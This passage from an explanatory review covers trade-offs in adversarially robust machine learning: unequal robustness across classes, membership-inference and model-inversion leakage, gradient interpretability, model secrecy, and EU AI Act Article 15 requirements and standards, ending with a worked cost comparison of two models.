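Clean accuracy fell by 23.5 points for cats and 4.3 points for cars, while accuracy under attack rose by 17.3 points for cats and 65.7 points for cars. But mistakes on clean inputs roughly tripled for both classes, so the wider gap in clean accuracy might only reflect a network that is worse overall.

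To test this, Xu and colleagues analysed a problem with two classes, one more spread out and therefore harder to classify. In a version where each input is a single number, the easy class is centred on −2 with a standard deviation of 1, the hard class is centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 2, and the attacker can move any input by 1. The boundary that gives the fewest mistakes is at −0.34 for ordinary inputs and at 0.24 under attack.

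| | Easy class wrong | Hard class wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boundary, no attack | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| Robust boundary, no attack | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.1% |
| Ordinary boundary, under attack | 25.5% | 25.1% | 25.3% |
| Robust boundary, under attack | 10.8% | 35.2% | 23.0% |

The attacker pushes the two classes towards each other. The easy class is tightly packed, so moving the boundary away from it saves more of its examples than it loses from the scattered, hard class. The average error falls, but the hard class does worse than before, even under attack. More data would not change this, because these are already the best boundaries for exactly known distributions, but a different aim would. In this example, a designer who accepts an average error under attack of 25.3% instead of 23.0% can treat the two classes almost equally.

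Xu and colleagues did something similar for CIFAR-10 by giving more weight in training to any class whose error was well above average. This cut the worst class's clean error from about 34% to 22.5% and raised the average only from 15.5% to 16.0%. It helped less under attack, where the worst class still had an error of 73.3%. When they increased the weight on attacked pictures of deer, fewer deer changed label under attack, but the network misclassified more of them before any attack. Training the weak classes against a larger attack budget worked better. Combining it with the extra weight cut the worst class's error under attack to 69.5% and the average from 56.4% to 52.7%, but lowered average clean accuracy by 1.5 points. On photographs of house numbers, the same combination also improved average clean accuracy.

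Much of the inequality is therefore a side effect of minimising the average error. Later methods mostly develop the same remedy. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) puts many of them into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{k} w_k \, R_k(\theta)$$

R is the average loss under attack for class k, and w is that class's weight. The methods choose the weights differently, and some focus on whichever class is currently worst. A network of limited size then uses more of its capacity on the hard classes. Unequal robustness between classes is still an open problem. *GF-Score* (2026) cites differences of over 30 points in robust accuracy between classes and lists several methods from 2025 and 2026 that aim to reduce them.

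These experiments used pictures of cats and cars, not people. Xu and colleagues warn that a robust face-recognition system might protect some ethnic groups less than others, but they did not test one. Reweighting would also be harder for face recognition, because the developer would need to know the ethnic group of the person in each training picture.

### Guessing who was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, an attacker guesses whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained the model on its patients' records, a correct guess reveals that someone was a patient there. Models are usually more confident about examples they were trained on, so the simplest attack is to guess that a record was in the training data whenever the model's confidence in the correct label is above a threshold.

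Song, Shokri and Mittal tried this on networks with six defences in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019). Half of the test pictures came from the training set, so random guesses would be right 50% of the time. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 with Mądry and colleagues' method.

| Training | Training pictures right under attack | New pictures right under attack | Membership guesses right |
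|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 57.4% |
| Adversarial, budget 2/255 | 99.99% | 82.2% | 66.5% |
| Adversarial, budget 4/255 | 99.9% | 70.0% | 72.4% |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 96.1% | 46.6% | 75.7% |

Adversarial training teaches the network to keep its answer constant in the neighbourhood of each training picture, but much of this constancy does not carry over to new pictures. An attacker can exploit the difference by altering a picture slightly and checking whether the network still recognises it. For the last network in the table, guessing "member" whenever it does would be right in

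$$\frac{96.1\% + (100\% - 46.6\%)}{2} \approx 75\%$$

of cases, nearly as often as the best threshold that Song and colleagues found. The attacker need not even alter the picture, since the network's confidence in the original gives 74.9%.

Song and colleagues also retrained the networks without individual training pictures. The robust network's confidence in the missing pictures changed more than the ordinary network's did, which supports the same explanation. With a more elaborate attack on the robust network, they guessed membership correctly for 90.6% of cats but 68.9% of cars. Cats, the class that lost the most accuracy in Xu and colleagues' experiment, were therefore also the most exposed, but without the same figures for an ordinary network, it is unclear how much of this comes from adversarial training.

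Some defences also increased the leak on data other than CIFAR-10. On photographs of faces, one defence with a guarantee raised the rate of correct guesses from 55.9% to 76.1%. On motion data from smartphones, adversarial training raised it from 55.4% to 60.1%. But on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the three defences with guarantees leaked less than ordinary training, with at most 52.7% of guesses correct against 57.1%. Those networks had fitted even their training pictures poorly, so there was less information to leak. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) repeats the finding that all six defences increased the leak but omits this exception.

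### Whether later work upheld the finding

*Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (Hayes, 2020) proved that adversarial training can either increase or decrease how much a model leaks about who was in its training data. The proof uses a linear classifier and features that average 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. To decide how to use a feature, multiply its value in each training example by that example's label and take the average. An ordinary classifier uses the feature correctly if this average is above zero, while an adversarially trained one needs it to exceed the attacker's budget. With ten examples, the average falls below zero for about 0.1% of features but below a budget of 0.5 for about 6%. A few examples can therefore decide whether the adversarially trained classifier uses a feature, which makes it depend more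 on which examples were in the training data.

In the same problem, a budget of 2 reduces the leak, but it also lets the attacker make an example of one class look like a typical example of the other, so this is hardly a realistic defence. Hayes also found that robust networks leaked less than ordinary ones when trained on only 200 to 500 CIFAR-10 pictures with the usual budget. As the training set grew, the leak from ordinary networks shrank faster, and at normal sizes the robust networks leaked more, as Song and colleagues had found.

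In most later explanations, the cause is overfitting, which means that a model does much better on its training data than on new data. *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (2024) attributes the extra leakage of robust models to overfitting, and Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, conjecture that overfitting and memorisation underlie the side effects of many defences. If so, better training should reduce the leak. Song and colleagues tested this with a method that makes a network's scores for attacked pictures resemble those for unaltered ones. On Fashion-MNIST, it reduced correct guesses from 64.5% to 51.5%, below the 57.1% of the ordinary network, and raised accuracy under attack from 68.1% to 78.7%, but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 90.9% to 87.0%. On the faces, the improved network still leaked more than the ordinary one.

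Lowering the network's confidence with temperature rescaling also reduced the leak, but this would worsen the under-confidence of most adversarially trained image networks. It also gives weak protection if the network outputs its full list of probabilities, because an attacker can undo the rescaling and recover the original scores up to a common shift.

The percentages leave it unclear how much harm these leaks could do. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argues that average accuracy is the wrong measure. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people were in a training set, and an attack is right about 75% of members and 75% of non-members. It correctly identifies 75 members but also labels 2,475 non-members as members, so about 97% of its "member" labels are wrong. An attack that identified only ten members, but made no mistakes, would be worse for those ten. Nobody seems to have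 retested adversarially trained networks by this stricter standard.

For models in general, the newer evidence is mixed. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that standard measures against overfitting greatly weaken a leading attack without reducing accuracy. But Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues note in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) that even models that do not overfit can expose a small subset of their training data.

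A stronger protection is differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing one record hardly changes the probability of any training result. The training program limits each example's influence and adds noise. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, models trained this way tend to be easier to fool, because the noise leaves their decision boundaries less smooth. Adversarial training makes the guarantee harder to calculate because it uses several altered versions of each record. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) states that differential privacy can widen differences in accuracy, particularly to the disadvantage of underrepresented groups.

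### Gradients that people can read

Robustness and explanation support each other better. Researchers can display a network's gradient, which measures how each pixel affects its error, as a picture. Tsipras and colleagues found in 2018 that these pictures look like noise for ordinarily trained networks but follow the object's edges and outlines for adversarially trained ones. This fits the radiologists' ratings in Han and colleagues' study.

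Their artificial problem suggests why. The averaging classifier relies on 10,000 weak features, so its gradient has no visible pattern, while the robust classifier's gradient points only to the strong feature. An ordinary image network's noisy map may be just as accurate, since the network relies on many faint patterns. The robust network's map is clearer because the network relies on features people can see.

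However, a robust prediction does not guarantee a robust explanation. Mahendran and colleagues describe attacks that change the explanation without changing the prediction, or the reverse. A small Lipschitz constant limits the size of the gradient, but not how abruptly its direction changes from one input to the next.

### Reconstructing a face

A model that relies on features people can see may also expose the people in its training data. In a model inversion attack, someone who has the parameters of a face-recognition network adjusts an artificial face until the network identifies it as a particular person with high confidence. The result may resemble that person if the network relies on visible features, but if it relies on faint patterns, the network can classify the image as that person even when it doesn't look like anyone.

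*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) tested defences designed to limit what a network retains about its training pictures. A separate network checked whether each reconstruction showed the right person. The attacker's budget in the last column is 0.0005, about an eighth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Recognisable reconstructions | Accuracy under attack |
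|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 78.0% | 84.7% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 77.0% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 19.0% | 0.0% |

The networks whose training faces were hardest to reconstruct were the easiest to fool. To test whether fragile features were the cause, Torp and colleagues reversed adversarial training. They altered a picture until the network classified it as a different person, then trained the network to label it as that person. The average share of recognisable reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%.

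Reducing overfitting would not remove this conflict. When Torp and colleagues trained a network on random labels, it memorised nearly its whole training set, yet the attack failed to reconstruct the faces. Another network was trained with more than 97% of the pixels in each picture hidden throughout, and 59% of the reconstructions from it were still recognisable, compared with 63% from an undefended network of similar accuracy. The attack's success depends on which features the network uses, so this looks more like a true trade-off than the leak of membership does.

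Every network in the table, including the undefended one, had an accuracy of 0% at the usual attack budget of 8/255. The table therefore compares fragile networks with even more fragile ones, and it does not measure how much an adversarially trained face network would reveal. Torp and colleagues also found that defences that obstruct the attacker's gradients did not follow the pattern. A follow-up in October, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), reports that these defences do follow it once the attacker adapts to them.

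### Openness and secrecy

Inversion attackers need the model's parameters, as did the researchers who attacked GenCast, which raises the question of whether developers should keep parameters secret. Weather researchers regularly publish their models' designs, parameters and known weaknesses, which lets others find errors and build on the work. But the same information helps an attacker calculate which false data would do the most damage. Mahendran and colleagues call this a trade-off between transparency and security.

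Explanations of a model's behaviour can help both its users and its attackers. Forecasters could analyse which observations reduce a model's errors most to decide which instruments to fund, but an attacker could use the same analysis to choose which satellite to tamper with. Explanations can also reveal where a model's decision changes, for example from "no storm" to "storm", and so where a small alteration to the input would be enough to flip it.

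Mahendran and colleagues do not consider openness a serious danger in itself, since an attacker who knows the model perfectly still has to break into the systems that supply its data. Secrecy can delay and weaken an attack, but it does not rule one out. Duddu and colleagues note that an attacker can train a substitute on the hidden model's outputs. For a weather model, the attacker might not need many outputs, because the designs of similar models and the ERA5 archive are public.

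Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except its key. Song and colleagues follow this principle when they let their attacker know how the developer trained the model. A model's parameters make a poor key because replacing them after a leak means training a new model that differs enough for the old attacks to fail, whereas a user can change a leaked password in a minute.

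Keeping a model secret makes it harder to find out whether it is secure. Croce and Hein, for example, needed access to the networks they retested. A developer who withholds the parameters can still invite selected outsiders to attack the model, but everyone else has to trust those outsiders' report.

The conflict between openness and security would largely disappear if a model were robust enough. RobustBench measures robust accuracy on the assumption that the attacker already has the model's parameters, so publishing them does not reduce the measured protection. The privacy risk of publishing a model depends on its training data. Mahendran and colleagues consider reconstruction of training data largely irrelevant to ECMWF's own models, because past weather is not sensitive and much of the data is already public. But a hospital or face-recognition company that published a robust network would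 give attackers what they need to look for the people in its training data.

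## Law and standards that ask for accuracy and security together

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make them accurate and secure. It sets no minimum for either, and developers choose how to balance the two and must justify their choice in writing. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates people's credit, and safety components in transport or robot-assisted surgery.

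### What Article 15 requires

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve and maintain "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out that the Act does not clearly define these terms. The Act also uses "robustness" differently from most researchers. It covers errors, faults and inconsistencies under robustness, but adversarial examples and data poisoning under cybersecurity. Robust accuracy, as measured by RobustBench, is therefore mainly evidence of what the Act calls cybersecurity.

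Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Taken literally, the phrase could justify any loss of accuracy, so it makes sense only together with the requirement for appropriate accuracy.

The rule on attacks is more flexible. A developer's security measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, and they must address data poisoning and adversarial examples "where appropriate". Mahendran and colleagues' white paper on weather forecasting quotes this passage but replaces those two words with an ellipsis, which makes the rule look stricter than it is. The measures may prevent, detect or respond to attacks, so the Act does not require adversarial training. A hospital supplier could rely partly on cryptographically signed scans instead.

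Article 8 still limits what counts as "appropriate", because it requires developers to take account of the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. If a published method gives the same protection but loses two points of clean accuracy, a developer whose own method loses seven will find it hard to call the result appropriate. An unchanged model's security can also fall below an appropriate level after the sale if someone invents a better attack.

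Lawyers are still working out what these provisions mean. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in them. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for when a measure is appropriate and state of the art, with stricter controls for greater risks.

### How a developer has to justify the balance

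Article 9 requires the developer to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The developer must identify and estimate the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This includes considering how the Act's requirements affect one another and striking an appropriate balance between them. The developer must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance, which makes it harder to train several models, choose one and then set a standard that it meets.

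The developer must also write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. Under Annex IV, it must include the decisions about any trade-off in the technical solutions used to meet these requirements, so a developer who gives up clean accuracy for security, or the reverse, has to record that decision. The documentation must also contain signed and dated test reports, and accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the system will be used. These group figures could reveal a defence that reduces accuracy slightly on average but a lot for one group.

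Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the developer has tested and that customers can expect. Customers could learn little from a robust accuracy figure without the threat model and perturbation budget used to measure it.

For most of the listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, developers assess their own compliance, so nobody outside the company has to review the balance between accuracy and security before the system goes on sale. Market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation later. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain it through those authorities when their work requires it.

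Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a checklist for showing compliance, includes yes/no items on whether the developer has documented accuracy, error rates and limits, and whether robustness test reports exist. An accurate but fragile model and a robust but less accurate one could both pass those items, so a reviewer who checks only that the documents exist will learn little about the balance between accuracy and robustness.

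### When the rules apply

As of December 2026, these duties do not apply to high-risk systems. Most of them were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The regulation cites the late arrival of standards and national authorities as reasons for the delay.

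The amendment did not change the wording of Article 15. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and concludes that the EU only bought itself time. Her conclusion holds for the balance between accuracy and security, which the delay leaves unresolved, though the standards bodies now have longer to work on it.

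Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, and developers may keep selling new copies of them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The exemption could discourage security improvements. If retraining an old model to resist attacks counts as a significant change, the developer must then bring the whole system into line with the Act, which they could avoid by leaving the model undefended.

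Article 15 already did not apply directly to cars, and the amendment put machinery, including robots, in the same group. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The amendment also repeats a link to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital parts. A high-risk system that meets the Act's conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. The developer would still have to show an appropriate level of accuracy separately.

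### Standards that are still missing

European standards are supposed to define "appropriate" in terms a developer can test. They are voluntary, but authorities presume that a system meets a legal requirement if it conforms to the corresponding harmonised standard, meaning one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal.

The Commission requested these standards in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. The organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. By then, one harmonised standard was ready. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work, so it does not specify how accurate or secure a system must be.

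The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft, which the German standards institute DIN (2026) published in May 2026 for comments until 15 July. Its scope includes adversarial examples, and DIN says it gives objective criteria for whether a measure "adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal". Such criteria could settle whether a defence is strong enough, but not whether it justifies the resulting loss of accuracy.

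Accuracy has had a less stable place in the plans. An earlier list on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, gave "Accuracy and robustness" as the second part of a planned framework for trustworthy AI. In the site's 2026 list, the second part covers transparency, and there are separate drafts on cybersecurity, risk management and evaluating the accuracy of computer vision. If separate documents set the tests for accuracy and security, resolving the conflict between them will probably be left to the risk management standard or the developer.

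To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final formal vote on a standard if the earlier round of national comments ends in approval. They will then deal with the comments in the next version, so a first edition could be published with faults reviewers have already pointed out. The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make it more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

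The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, and Article 15 requires it to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. A public benchmark like RobustBench could serve as a model, although it covers only small changes to images.

### Weather forecasts and voluntary codes

Mahendran and colleagues write that the Act does not specifically regulate weather forecasting, because issuing warnings is a matter for sovereign states. Schmidt and colleagues state more directly that AI systems for meteorology are not high-risk. In their white papers, both groups see the Act's requirements as a guide for voluntary codes of conduct, and Mahendran and colleagues recommend that these codes cover cybersecurity and human oversight.

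Their conclusion fits a national weather service better than it fits all the companies that use forecasts. The Act's high-risk uses include safety components in the supply of electricity. Under the amended definition, a component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A wind-power forecast that a grid operator relies on to prevent blackouts might qualify, while the same forecast used by an electricity trader probably would not.

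A voluntary code could still ask weather services to report their forecast errors with and without an attack. This would help test the white paper's argument that most adversarial training would make weather models worse. But services could refuse to report the results, because the code would not be binding.

### NIST's advice

In the United States, the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, covers the same conflict but is not legally binding. In it, Vassilev and colleagues write that developers cannot maximise all the properties of a trustworthy system at once. Systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to be less robust and less fair, and systems optimised for robustness may be less accurate and less fair. The taxonomy also names conflicts between robustness and explainability, and between privacy and fairness. The conflict between robustness and explainability is less clear-cut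 than the others, since adversarial training makes the gradients of image networks easier for people to read.

NIST expects that most organisations will have to accept some trade-off and decide which properties matter most for the particular system and use, taking account of the system's wider economic and social effects. It advises them to test defences against attackers who try to defeat them. Because few defences come with guarantees, it also suggests measures beyond such tests, such as deciding how much risk is tolerable in a given application. This resembles the process in Article 9, but NIST gives no formula for weighing one property against another, and organisations do not have to show a regulator the result.

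### Choosing between two models

Suppose a developer has two models. Model A is right on 95% of ordinary inputs and 10% of attacked ones. Model B is right on 88% and 60%. For every 100 ordinary inputs, B makes 7 more mistakes than A, and for every 100 attacked inputs it makes 50 fewer. Let q be the share of inputs that attackers alter, and let a successful attack do c times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. B does less harm in total when 0.50 × c × q is greater than 0.07 × (1 − q), which means

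$$q > \frac{0.07}{0.07 + 0.50\,c}$$

| Harm from a successful attack, compared with an ordinary mistake | Share of inputs under attack above which B is better |
|---|---|
| One-tenth | 58% |
| Equal | 12.3% (about 1 in 8) |
| 10 times | 1.4% (about 1 in 72) |
| 100 times | 0.14% (about 1 in 715) |
| 1,000 times | 0.014% (about 1 in 7,100) |

If 1% of 100,000 inputs are attacked, A makes 5,850 mistakes and B makes 12,280. If every mistake does equal harm, A is clearly better. If each successful attack does as much harm as 100 ordinary mistakes, B is better, because A does as much harm as 94,950 ordinary mistakes and B as much as 51,880.

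The answer also depends on B's robust accuracy, which a better attack could lower. If that accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, B would prevent only 20 mistakes per 100 attacked inputs, and the break-even point for equal harm would rise from 12.3% to 26%.

Attackers can also choose their targets. If an attack is worth attempting only when it succeeds more than half the time, attackers would target A, where 90% of attacks succeed, and not B, where 40% do. If all errors were equally harmful, B would be better once attackers altered more than 8.2% of A's inputs. A developer who assumes the same number of attacks on both models may therefore undervalue the defence.

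Developers can also add defences outside the model, such as requiring signed inputs. If signing stopped 95% of attacks before they reached either model, and a successful attack did 100 times the harm of an ordinary error, B would be the better choice only if attackers targeted more than about 2.7% of inputs, compared with 0.14% without signing. A developer who compares only the two models could give up seven points of accuracy for protection that another defence would provide with less sacrifice.

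Once the rules apply, a regulator could ask for most of the numbers in this calculation. The test reports should show both accuracies, the threat model and the attacks the developer tried. The risk management file should contain estimates of how often attacks will happen and how much harm they will do. The record of trade-offs should give the developer's reasons for choosing one model and list the other defences the developer considered.

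The harm ratio, c, will be the hardest number to check. The frequency of attacks may be hard to estimate because they are rare, but c also requires a judgement about whose losses count. Suppose applicants hide text in their CVs to fool a program that ranks them. The employer may care most about avoiding hiring a cheat, while honest applicants are harmed by the extra mistakes of a less accurate model. Article 9 concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the employer's commercial loss should not be the only factor in setting c. The Act does not set a value for c, so a regulator who disagrees with the developer's figure would have to argue that the resulting balance is not "appropriate".
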